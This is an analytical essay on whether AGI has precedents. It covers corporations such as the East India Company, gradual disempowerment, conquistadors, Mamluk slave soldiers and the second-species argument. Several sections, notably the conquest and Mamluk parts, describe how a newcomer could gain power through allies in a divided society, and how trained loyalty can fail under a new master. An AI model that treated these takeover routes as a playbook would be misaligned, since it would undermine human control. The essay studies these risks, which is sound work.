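*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) applies Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of an agent to the corporation. That definition is broad enough to include a light switch, but Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent must hold knowledge and draw inferences from it. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, and most of it in its employees' memories and habits. It draws inferences when somebody makes a proposal and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.

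Kuipers's best evidence is that Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. He accepts that other managers pushed Jobs out, but says that such a struggle is also how a company makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons settle what a person does. He concedes that the argument fails for a tiny firm, which acts exactly as its owner does.

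List (2021) argues more generally, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, that if we cannot explain how something behaves without crediting it with aims, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List excludes striking workers as a group, because each striker's own reasons explain the strike well enough.

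"The company decided" cannot always be shorthand for what most of its directors decided. A puzzle known as the discursive dilemma shows why. Suppose that a company's rules require it to build a new factory if demand for the product will last and the company can afford the building. Its three directors disagree about both conditions.

| Director | Will demand last? | Can we afford it? | Should we build? |
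|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bashir | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition wins by two votes to one, but only Anna accepts both. If the board votes on the conditions and then follows its rule, the company builds a factory that two of its three directors oppose. If it votes directly on the factory, the company does not build, even though its minutes record that both conditions for building hold. Here the board can't both respect the majority on every question and be consistent.

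The directors might also vote on a third condition, such as whether the site is suitable. If Anna doubts the demand, Bashir the money and Clara the site, each condition again wins by two to one, and the company builds a factory that no director wants. List refers to formal results of this kind, in which a group holds a view that none of its members holds.

So a company's decision can differ from what its directors think, even though their votes determine it, but this does not mean the company has a mind. A board that applied its rule blindly would no more be making a decision than a thermostat does. Real directors would read the minutes, notice that they were about to build something nobody wanted, and change the rule. Companies pass the decision test because people inside them look ahead like this and a procedure then commits the whole company to the result. A particular ministry or firm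 has such a procedure, but bureaucracy in general does not, and neither does a market.

Whether a company has aims of its own is less clear. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business exists mainly for its stockholders' profit, and that directors may choose the means but not the end. On that view, other people would set a company's final goal. Kuipers cites legal scholars who think the rule is looser, since directors may also consider employees, customers or the environment if they can connect these with the shareholders' long-term interest. He also points to self-preservation, an aim that no founder has to write down. Companies that neglect their survival tend to disappear, so most of those still in business protect themselves, for example with "poison pill" schemes that make a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive.

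### The East India Company

The English East India Company is probably the most extreme case of a corporation that outgrew its purpose. It began with just over two hundred merchants and investors who wanted spices. On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave them a charter with a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. For the next century and a half the Company traded from coastal settlements, mostly with the permission of Indian rulers, and employed soldiers to guard its warehouses.

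The East India Company, a trading firm with its head office in the City of London, fought the Mughal Empire in 1686–90 and lost. From the 1740s it fought its French rival. After a small Company force won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the Company could choose who ruled Bengal. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, whose side had lost a battle to the Company the year before, granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for a promised 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company now taxed perhaps 20 million people.

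The East India Company made decisions through 24 directors, elected by its shareholders, who met in committees and sent out detailed orders. But a letter took about six months to reach India, so governors there often acted before explaining their decisions to London. In 1784 an Act of Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the nation. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, nevertheless conquered enormous territories, while the directors complained about the cost.

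The East India Company's aims also changed. It began as a trading venture and ended as a government that did no trading after 1833. No one had planned this in 1600, and the charter did not dictate it. Directors and governors brought it about over several generations, for reasons that included dividends, fear of the French and their own fortunes. By the 1830s, many Company officials thought of their work as governing rather than as business, although one could argue that profit was the aim throughout and taxation was just a better means to it.

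The East India Company always needed people to run it, but it outlasted generations of its employees and grew through its own activity. Its taxes paid for soldiers, who won territory that yielded more taxes. The Company had about 18,000 troops in 1763 and about 150,000 in 1805, and by 1857 its armies included more than 230,000 Indian soldiers. This growth did not require anyone in Britain to decide that a company should have one of the largest armies in the world.

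People in Bengal had no choice but to adjust to the East India Company's rule. When the rains failed, the famine of 1769–70 killed millions. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal two years later, put the loss at a third or more of the population. He also told the Company's directors that it had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. Tax collection continued even though some of the people carrying it out must have seen what was happening.

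### How Parliament regained control

Parliament was slow to act. From 1767 the government took £400,000 a year from the Company, and many MPs owned its stock. Parliament got its opportunity in 1772, when a credit crisis left the Company unable to pay its debts and forced it to ask the Treasury for help.

The British government lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions. That year's Regulating Act named a governor-general and a council of four to run Bengal, set up a court in Calcutta with judges appointed by the Crown, and required the Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. The Act of 1784 created a Board of Control in London that could rewrite the directors' orders. The Company's charter needed renewing every twenty years, which gave Parliament regular chances to bargain. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India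 in 1813 and its trade altogether in 1833.

In 1857 much of the Bengal army rebelled. Once British troops and the Indian regiments that stayed loyal had put the rebellion down, the Government of India Act 1858 transferred the East India Company's territories, revenues and armies to the Crown. Parliament passed the Act despite a petition from the Company, drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked in its London office for 35 years. The Company then did little more than pay dividends until an 1873 Act dissolved it on 1 June 1874. Its shareholders received £200 for every £100 of stock.

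Parliament won without fighting the Company because the Company depended on Britain for its charter, loans, ships, officers and naval protection. Its directors also lived within reach of the English courts. After the transfer, nearly all its officials kept doing the same work for a new employer. The main exception was a group of the Company's European soldiers, who protested that nobody had asked them or offered them a bounty for re-enlisting. About 10,000 took their discharge, and the army managed without them.

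This is fairly good evidence that a government can regain control of an artificial agent that has gone far beyond its makers' intentions. But it took 85 years, and only people in Britain regained any control. Indians had no vote in Parliament and could not override the Company or the Crown that replaced it. Parliament's successful methods also depended on the Company's needs. Parliament would have had much less to bargain with if the Company had been able to finance itself, do without recruits and operate from anywhere.

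No company today has the East India Company's powers. In a 2023 interview with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*), Runciman observes that even the most powerful technology firms have neither an army nor a currency. When Facebook planned to launch a currency, Libra, the US Treasury stopped it. Kuipers is more concerned about the balance of power between states and companies. Companies can keep their headquarters wherever the law suits them, and they can spend money on changing the law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) recounts that the US Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that the constitutional protection of free speech covers corporations, and in 2014 extended religious freedom to privately held ones. Kuipers does not expect companies to exterminate people, but in his pessimistic scenario they would keep us as we keep dairy cows.

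### People who can refuse

The main objection to this view is that states and corporations consist of human beings. Donohoe, then an Irish minister and president of the Eurogroup of finance ministers, raised it in 2023 in *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman’s The Handover*. He wrote that states and corporations "ultimately do not have a life of their own" because they do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. He also noted that corporations depend on a legal framework that states create.

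A recent example supports him. Lewis and Runciman were speaking just after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Runciman compared it to being fired by ChatGPT, since the company's odd internal structure had produced a result that hardly anyone seemed to understand. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees could overturn the board's decision because the company was worth very little without them. The same can happen to a state. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered an assault on the Russian parliament, the commanders refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

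Runciman expected this objection, and asks in his introduction whether states and corporations are "just an extension of us". He answers that we cannot explain how they came to dominate the world if we treat them only as the sum of their members' thoughts and actions, and that doing so excuses them from responsibility for the choices they make on our behalf. Individual members also have less power to refuse than Donohoe's remark suggests. A tax collector in Bengal who resigned in 1770 would have lost his salary, and the Company would have replaced him. OpenAI's staff succeeded because nearly all of them acted together and Microsoft, one of the company's biggest investors, had offered them jobs.

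Runciman's reply counts against the view that a state is merely a crowd, but it doesn't show, and he doesn't claim, that a state could function without people. He accepts that states and corporations have so far remained partly human. The second premise of the no-precedent argument therefore withstands the strongest objection to it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an organisation that can act only through people can still do things that hardly any of them would have chosen.

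| Agent | Decides | Own aims | Runs without people | Grows or copies itself | Forces people to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern state | Yes, through its officials | Yes, through its rulers and voters | No | Yes, through its people | Yes |
| Large corporation | Yes, through its directors | In part, within limits set by law and owners | No | Yes, through its staff | Yes, but a determined state can override it |
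| East India Company | Yes, through its directors and governors | Yes, though arguably only profit | No | Yes, through its soldiers and tax collectors | Yes in India; in Britain, less and less after 1773 |

### If institutions stopped needing people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which develops the idea of "gradual disempowerment", argues that the limitation recorded in the third column is a large part of the reason institutions serve people at all. We influence economies and governments openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because they cannot work unless we take part. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, teach them to read and avoid provoking them too far.

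AI could weaken both kinds of influence without any system seizing power. Firms would replace staff with machines that did the job better or more cheaply, and firms that held out would lose business, as mill owners without power looms did. Ministries would replace staff too. If a government came to draw most of its revenue from a few companies whose machines did nearly all the work, elections could continue, but the government could ignore the results without fearing a general strike, a tax revolt or soldiers who refused to fire. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this slow loss of influence with the sudden takeover that most writing on AI risk describes.

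There is some historical support for the argument that institutions treat people better when they need them. Political scientists have long noticed that governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less democratic. The cause is disputed, however, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The East India Company fits the argument less well, because it depended on the labour of Bengal's cultivators for its revenue and still let them starve. Slave-owners likewise depended on slaves to grow sugar. An institution's need for people seems to protect them only when they can withhold what it needs, by leaving, striking or fighting. If so, people could lose this protection well before machines take every job, because a strike fails once an employer can replace enough of the strikers.

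*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of the best-known accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because people who were losing their jobs would still have votes for some years and might use them to slow the process. But they would have to act before their influence had gone, and Parliament's record with the Company suggests that governments tend to wait for a crisis.

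### Whether a corporation is a superintelligence

Some people conclude that we already live among superintelligences. A large company can design an airliner, which no individual could, and it can operate around the clock and outlive its employees. If that counts as superhuman intelligence, we could learn a good deal from our experience with companies about how people would fare alongside machines more intelligent than they are.

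A company is superhuman mainly in how much it can do. Ten thousand engineers can work on ten thousand parts of an aircraft at once, but when one part poses a really hard problem, the solution usually has to occur to one person. Hiring more engineers makes it more likely that someone will see the solution, but it doesn't make any of them cleverer. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move with the help of expert advisers. The team played far better than most of its members could have alone, and Kasparov won but found the game extremely difficult.

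Kuipers thinks corporations are intelligent but lack imagination, and that Apple relied on Jobs to picture products that did not exist yet. Runciman says the state is "no smarter than the rest of us". When Parliament investigated the East India Company in 1772, MPs could read the accounts, question the witnesses and work out what had gone wrong, because nobody at the Company could think of a scheme that no MP could understand.

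States and corporations are useful precedents for living with something stronger than we are, but poor ones for something that understands more than we do. They are still relevant to AGI, which by the usual definition might only equal a capable person. Thousands of copies of such a system working together for one owner would at first look quite like a large firm, except that the staff would work much faster and could not be hired away. The comparison would become less accurate as the copies became more capable.

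### Companies without human staff

In 2012 Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with "no humans at all, workers or even shareholders". He thought this could become a plausible goal for companies that saw human work purely as a means to an end. The second premise would not apply to such a corporation, so it matters whether the law would allow one.

Fourie gives the corporation as the standard example of a collective, legal, non-human agent. Lawyers have never agreed on why the law treats it as a person. Chesterman (2026) sets out the main theories in *From Slaves to Synths?*. One is that the corporation is just a convenient name for a set of agreements among people, and another is that it is a fiction created by the state. Realists hold that a corporation develops interests and an identity of its own, which the law merely recognises.

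In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. Chesterman thinks the analogy with corporations fails because we can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human beings, whereas even the makers of an AI system may be unable to explain what it did. He also sees an obvious potential for abuse, since the manufacturer of a driverless car with legal personality could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. He concludes that states could give AI systems legal personality but don't have to, and that for now they shouldn't.

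Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want a different kind of recognition for some AI systems, without personhood. They describe the usual picture of society as having three actors, people, the state and enterprises, which use technologies to deal with one another. They argue that some AI systems have become a fourth actor, and compare this with the history of the corporation, which the law came to treat as an actor because people were already negotiating with it and trying to regulate it. The systems they have in mind pool information from huge numbers of sources, have value judgements built into them, work in ways their designers cannot fully interpret, and are hard to remove once an institution relies on them. They propose constitutional checks and balances among all four actors.

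A large company also has those four features. A bank's fraud detector may be hard for customers and its own programmers to understand, but the bank bought it, benefits from it and can be held responsible for it, so it fits under "enterprises". A fourth category is useful only for systems whose behaviour nobody can sensibly attribute to an owner. The checks and balances that the proposal borrows have also worked partly because people staff every branch of government, and some of them will refuse improper orders.

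*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a legal person that humans would own and AIs would manage. The proposal responds to the problem that a court may be unable to tell which AI agent in a swarm committed a fraud if some of the agents have since merged, split or vanished. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, so every such act would be traceable to an identifiable owner.

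They also expect A-corps to behave more coherently than loose swarms of AIs. AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and they would hold both through the A-corp. Its managers would therefore try to share control only with other AIs that had the same goals, and an A-corp that chose badly would lose its resources and go under. Those that survived would have stable aims and something to lose, so fines would deter them as they deter ordinary companies.

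Parliament used this leverage in 1773, and it might well work on an A-corp that could get computing power only by lawful means. But the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues describe would make its own decisions, pursue aims its owners had not fully chosen and accumulate resources without human direction. It would come much closer to passing the five tests than the East India Company ever did, and it would have no employees who could threaten to resign. One present obstacle to such a body is that Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Its legislature could change that rule, but would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

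## Conquerors, slave soldiers and stronger species

States and corporations may not count as independent forces because they act only through their staff. Conquerors such as Hernán Cortés do count, since they made their own decisions and had their own aims. Those who argue that AGI has no precedent exclude such rivals because nobody built them, but that matters only if their origin affected how they won. If they won through better weapons, useful allies or a master's dependence on them, a machine might win in the same way.

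### Three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, uses three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that an AI system starting out in one laboratory could take over the world without becoming stronger than everyone else combined. People who study AI risk have often assumed otherwise. One version of their assumption, which Kokotajlo calls "the China argument", is that an AI would need almost godlike powers to take over the world, because China is far more capable than any individual and still can't do it.

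Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, perhaps 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought some of the peoples along his route and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. When the emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the capital, Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him for some months. The governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, sent a force about twice as large as his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and the city revolted. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards had to fight their way out at night, with heavy losses.

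They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never managed to conquer. By May 1521 Cortés was back at Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats for fighting on the lake, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The city fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons had just fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed him, killed his retinue and took him prisoner. For months Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa. Then he had Atahualpa killed, allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and installed puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and raised an army that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil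 war among themselves, and did not defeat the last independent Inca state until 1572.

In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean. He took Goa, Malacca and other strongholds within a few years, usually with only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannon, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, because he failed that year to capture Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

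Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world in a short time, despite four handicaps:

1. It begins with a tiny share of the world's resources.
2. Its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not by much.
3. It knows very little about the places it is invading.
4. Its members are busy fighting one another.

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons were the whole explanation. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, he thinks they would probably not have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans also had more practice at conquest. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro had talked to Cortés. The Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat, and they let a stranger with soldiers come close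 to their emperor. By contrast, when an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force Japan open, the Japanese government already knew about the expedition from Dutch traders. Japan modernised without losing its independence, though Kokotajlo accepts that other causes may have mattered more.

A few months later Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as mainly a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey him, partly by beating his rivals. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so he can start small. On this view, an AI takeover might be a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers become the real rulers of the winning side.

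### How much smallpox explains

In a comment on the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main reason the European conquests in the Americas succeeded. People there had no immunity to smallpox, measles or influenza. Smallpox caused the Inca civil war by killing the emperor, and by one estimate it killed between 60 and 90 per cent of the Inca population within a few years. In Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, Europeans conquered rather little until the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria. If Barnett is right, anyone drawing lessons for AI should worry much more about engineered pandemics than about small advantages in cunning.

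Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that even a terrible epidemic left the Spaniards hopelessly outnumbered. If 500 Spaniards faced an empire of five million, they would be outnumbered 10,000 to one. If nine in ten of the empire's people then died, the odds would still be 1,000 to one, and a Spanish victory would be nearly as surprising. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its chain of command collapses, the survivors are ill or nursing the sick, and nobody brings in the harvest. Another reader suggested that Barnett meant a loss of strength of 99.9 per cent or more. In the example, that would reduce the odds to ten to one or less, which well-armed soldiers have often overcome.

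The timing of smallpox in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument. The disease arrived in 1520, after Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala, and it killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs. Kokotajlo also thinks that about half the population had died by the time of the conquests, and that later epidemics caused the rest of the losses. The Black Death was comparable, and he knew of no band of adventurers that took over a European kingdom after it. At one point he added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading what he called "three giant history books". He still endorsed the essay in a later review.

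He read William Prescott's histories of Mexico and Peru, published in the 1840s, which modern specialists have worked hard to get away from. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests. Dyck argues that scholars have spent much of five centuries on the misleading question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Only between one in 80 and one in 200 of the besiegers of Tenochtitlan were Spanish. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians reviewed, treats the city's fall as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of Mesoamerica. Matthew Restall, the best known of them, now regrets having written of "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

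According to Dyck, these historians also play down disease and technology as explanations. Alan Covey, for instance, describes Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. However, a military historian quoted by one reader of the AI Impacts essay thinks the gap in weapons was enormous. He says American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, and that any one of steel, horses or disciplined infantry would probably have been decisive. He adds that no other ships in the Indian Ocean could beat Portuguese warships. If he is right, Kokotajlo has underestimated the advantage the conquerors needed, and their victories are weaker evidence that an AI with a slight lead could win.

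Gardiner offers a way to combine these explanations in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal. The Aztecs left local rulers in place and relied on frightening displays of force to keep them paying tribute. This took few resources and worked well while nobody nearby could challenge the Aztecs, but it gave the subject cities little reason to stay loyal. Tlaxcala had too few soldiers to threaten the empire unless other cities changed sides, and many did once Spanish weapons and smallpox made the Aztecs look beatable. This seems the most plausible account of the conquest of Mexico. On this view, the epidemic could have mattered a great deal without killing nine people in ten, because the outcome depended on whether the subject cities still expected the Aztecs to win.

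The Tlaxcalan alliance with Cortés supports Kokotajlo's later view of conquest as diplomacy better than his picture of a tiny force overcoming an empire. The Tlaxcalans were using Cortés against an old enemy, and they were right to think he could help. They got favoured treatment afterwards, although the Spaniards broke their treaties with other allies and came to rule the whole region. An AI system might likewise gain power with the help of companies or governments that each had a sensible reason to use it against a competitor. It would need a divided society and something to offer, and neither seems hard to find.

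Many expeditions failed, which matters when estimating the odds of success. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought beside Cortés, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire in 1534, but he lost many of his followers in the Andean snow and found that another Spaniard had got there first. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or something similar.

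The Spanish crown, unlike the Aztecs, eventually brought the conquistadors under control. Cortés had acted illegally, but he wanted the king to pardon him and make him governor, so he sent treasure and long letters to Spain. The king appointed him, removed him within a few years, and later sent a viceroy. In Peru, Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a rebellion that killed the first viceroy in 1546. The king sent a priest with authority to grant pardons, most of Gonzalo's army deserted, and the priest had him executed in 1548. Like the East India Company, the conquistadors could be pressured because they wanted things that only their own government could give them. The Aztecs and Incas controlled nothing comparable except gold, which the Spaniards could take.

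### Slave soldiers who took Egypt

Unlike the Aztecs, Egypt's rulers had trained the soldiers who replaced them in 1250. These soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned". Dealers bought boys on the steppe north of the Black Sea and sold them in Egypt, where their owner had them converted to Islam and trained for years in riding and archery. He usually freed them when they joined his army. In theory, a boy with no relatives, land or friends in the country would be loyal to the man who had raised him.

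Al-Salih Ayyub, a great-nephew of Saladin, had good reason to want such soldiers. His relatives ruled rival territories in Syria and often fought him. In 1239 most of his troops deserted him there and a cousin imprisoned him, but a small group of Mamluks stayed loyal. He became sultan of Egypt the next year and began buying more boys than his predecessors had. The Mongols were then conquering the steppe, so a great many captives were for sale. Al-Salih housed his best regiment, of perhaps a thousand men, on an island in the Nile, and it became known as the Bahriyya, from the word for the river.

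In June 1249 Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army. Al-Salih died that November, and his widow, Shajar al-Durr, kept his death secret while the generals organised the defence. In February 1250 the Bahriyya trapped and destroyed the French vanguard in the streets of Mansurah, and in April the Egyptians captured Louis himself. By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived from a distant province. He gave the best posts to followers he had brought with him, and chroniclers report that when drunk he would slice the tops off candles and say he would do the same to the Bahriyya. On 2 May officers of the Bahriyya killed him. Jean de Joinville, a French knight they were holding prisoner nearby, recalled that the sultan fled from a burning tower into the river, where they caught him. Shajar al-Durr reigned for about three months before the Mamluk commander Aybak took the throne.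 Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

Al-Salih had controlled the Bahriyya because he paid and promoted its men and because they were personally attached to him. Both ended when he died, and the men had no such attachment to his son, Turanshah. Another regiment might have kept the Bahriyya in check, but the Bahriyya had just saved the country, and nobody else could have fought the crusaders as well. Turanshah threatened its men when he needed them most.

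The training had mostly worked. Al-Salih got soldiers who were loyal to him when his relatives were not. He seems to have assumed that they would also serve his dynasty, which he could not test while he was alive. Anyone who trains an agent to be loyal runs a similar risk, because its good behaviour under one master is weak evidence of how it will behave under the next.

The Mamluks had to buy recruits from foreign dealers for as long as they ruled Egypt, because their own sons could not normally join the elite regiments. Yet the dealers never gained control of the country, because the Mamluks collected the taxes and could pay. AI's need for people to supply it with chips and electricity is therefore less reassuring than is often assumed, since suppliers have power over a customer only if they can agree to stop selling.

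Other rulers who relied on slave soldiers had mixed results. Turkish guards killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Samarra in 861, and they installed and removed his successors for most of the next decade. The Ottoman sultans did better with the Janissaries, an infantry corps that began with boys taken from Christian families. Janissaries deposed several sultans and killed at least one, but in more than four centuries they never replaced the dynasty. In 1826 Mahmud II turned his artillery on their barracks and abolished the corps. He could do this because he had first secured the loyalty of troops who would fire on the Janissaries, which Turanshah had not done.

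Of the rivals in these histories, the Mamluks came closest to being built by people, much closer than Cortés did. A sultan chose where the boys came from, what they believed and what they could do. But he did not give them the ability to make decisions or want things, just as pig farmers did not give it to feral pigs. The premise that nobody built the rivals of the past therefore holds.

### Gorillas and the second-species argument

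Gorillas and people share an ancestor that lived perhaps ten million years ago. There are now more than eight billion people, and whether gorillas survive depends mostly on what people do with the forests where gorillas live. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls the question of whether we could keep our supremacy in a world with much more intelligent machines the "gorilla problem". AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes him alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked why chimpanzees had not flicked the off switch to humanity. Bostrom answered that people are intelligent enough to foresee threats and plan around them, as a superintelligent machine would be.

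The fullest version comes from Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*. People control the world, Richard Ngo argues, because intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If AIs became better at this and did not want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

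1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

In his conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo is most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that they will be agents with large-scale goals. He gives no figures, but if each of the argument's four steps had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41 per cent. That is still far too high for comfort, and Ngo separates how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously to take it.

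In January 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument to two sentences, saying that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic", and that a similar comparison with approaching aliens overlooks that "we get to build the aliens in question". He still likes the argument as a way to prompt the right intuition. But it assumes most of what Ngo tries to prove, since a species more powerful than us could already do what it liked with us. It also leaves open whether that species would harm us.

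### Culture and drive

Intelligence does not reliably bring power among animals. In its page on the argument, AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. It also suggests that people rule other animals less because of individual brainpower than because they store and share knowledge. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and until roughly 12,000 years ago everybody lived by hunting and gathering. The biggest change since then has been in how much each generation can learn from earlier ones.

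Ngo largely accepts this. He lists three main differences between people and chimpanzees: our bigger brains, a set of small adaptations that help us learn from one another, such as babies' close attention to speech, and the rich culture we grow up in. He thinks it unlikely that our basic way of thinking changed much, because the two species' brains are so similar and had little time to diverge.

The importance of culture is partly reassuring, because a new AGI would face billions of people with laws, armies and libraries. Its makers would be in a far better position than gorillas were. But gorillas cannot read our books, whereas an AI system can learn from nearly everything people have written. A child needs about twenty years to absorb a small part of that and then has to teach the next child from the beginning, while copies of a computer program can start with everything the original learned.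 An AGI would therefore resemble the Spaniards in Mexico more than the first humans, as a newcomer that could quickly learn the languages and politics of an established society.

Cortés and Moctezuma belonged to the same species, and this did not prevent the conquest of Mexico. The conquests therefore give little reason to be reassured, as some people are, that an AGI would be less alien because it learned from human writing.

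Ngo adds that people succeeded partly because of a relentless drive to survive and thrive. Evolution gave every surviving animal some such drive, but nobody knows whether an AGI would have one. This uncertainty is the main reason to doubt the comparison with species, and it makes it more plausible that people would keep control. Ngo concedes that his arguments about AGIs' goals may treat AGIs too much like humans, though he finds it unclear how else to reason about a generally intelligent system.

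### Species that need each other

Many species that live together do not compete for control. Fig trees rely on wasps to pollinate them, and the wasps can breed only inside figs. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees and take the honey, and then the birds eat the wax. The difference in intelligence doesn't matter here because each partner gets something it couldn't easily get alone. Carlsmith complains that the usual story about AI leaves out most of the ways one species can relate to another and keeps only the conflict.

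People and AGIs might well begin with such a partnership, as Butler expected in 1863. But partnerships last only while each side remains useful to the other. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, when the animals still did much of the ploughing. Tractors took over the work, and by 1960 there were about 3 million, though no one had set out to get rid of horses as a species.

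Being useful also doesn't guarantee having any say. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people want to eat them and their eggs. In numbers, chickens have gained more from living with humans than almost any other bird, yet they have no control over how they live. Mutual dependence between people and AGIs could likewise help people survive without keeping them free.

### Designing the newcomer

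No species before us had a chance to design its successor. AI developers can try to choose what a system will want, examine its inner workings and keep it in a laboratory until it seems safe, and they can decline to release it if it fails its tests. The ancestors of gorillas could do none of this with early humans. This advantage is probably the best reason to expect a different outcome for people than for gorillas.

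The size of the advantage depends on how precisely developers can choose a system's motives. *AGI safety from first principles* treats the training objective as a tool for shaping those motives rather than a specification of them, so they can turn out differently from what developers intended. Animal breeders have had the same difficulty. Dog breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, but the geneticist Warwick Kerr had much less time. He brought African honeybees to Brazil in 1956 to breed a strain that would do well in the tropics, and the next year 26 swarms escaped after a visitor removed the screens that kept the queens in their hives. The bees crossed with local ones, and their descendants, which defend their nests far more fiercely than European bees, reached Texas in 1990.

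Design also introduces a danger that gorillas never faced, which is competition among the designers. AI companies and governments have reasons to make their systems more capable before their rivals do, and hurrying leaves less time to find mistakes. Past extinctions of large mammals are consistent with the idea that gradual exposure to a stronger species helps. North and South America lost most of their large mammals after people arrived, whereas Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people, lost far fewer. Scientists still argue about how much of the difference was due to climate.

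### Scores and what they leave out

For a group of people, the test of running without people has to mean running without those they displace or rule.

| Case | Decides | Own aims | Runs without people | Grows or copies itself | Forces people to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquistadors | Yes | Yes | No, they needed native soldiers, porters and food | Yes, through recruits and allies | Yes, except the Spanish crown |
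| Mamluks in Egypt | Yes | Yes | No, they lived on Egyptian taxes | Yes, by buying recruits | Yes, until 1517 |
| Humans, as gorillas meet them | Yes | Yes | Yes, without gorillas | Yes | Yes, gorillas must adjust |

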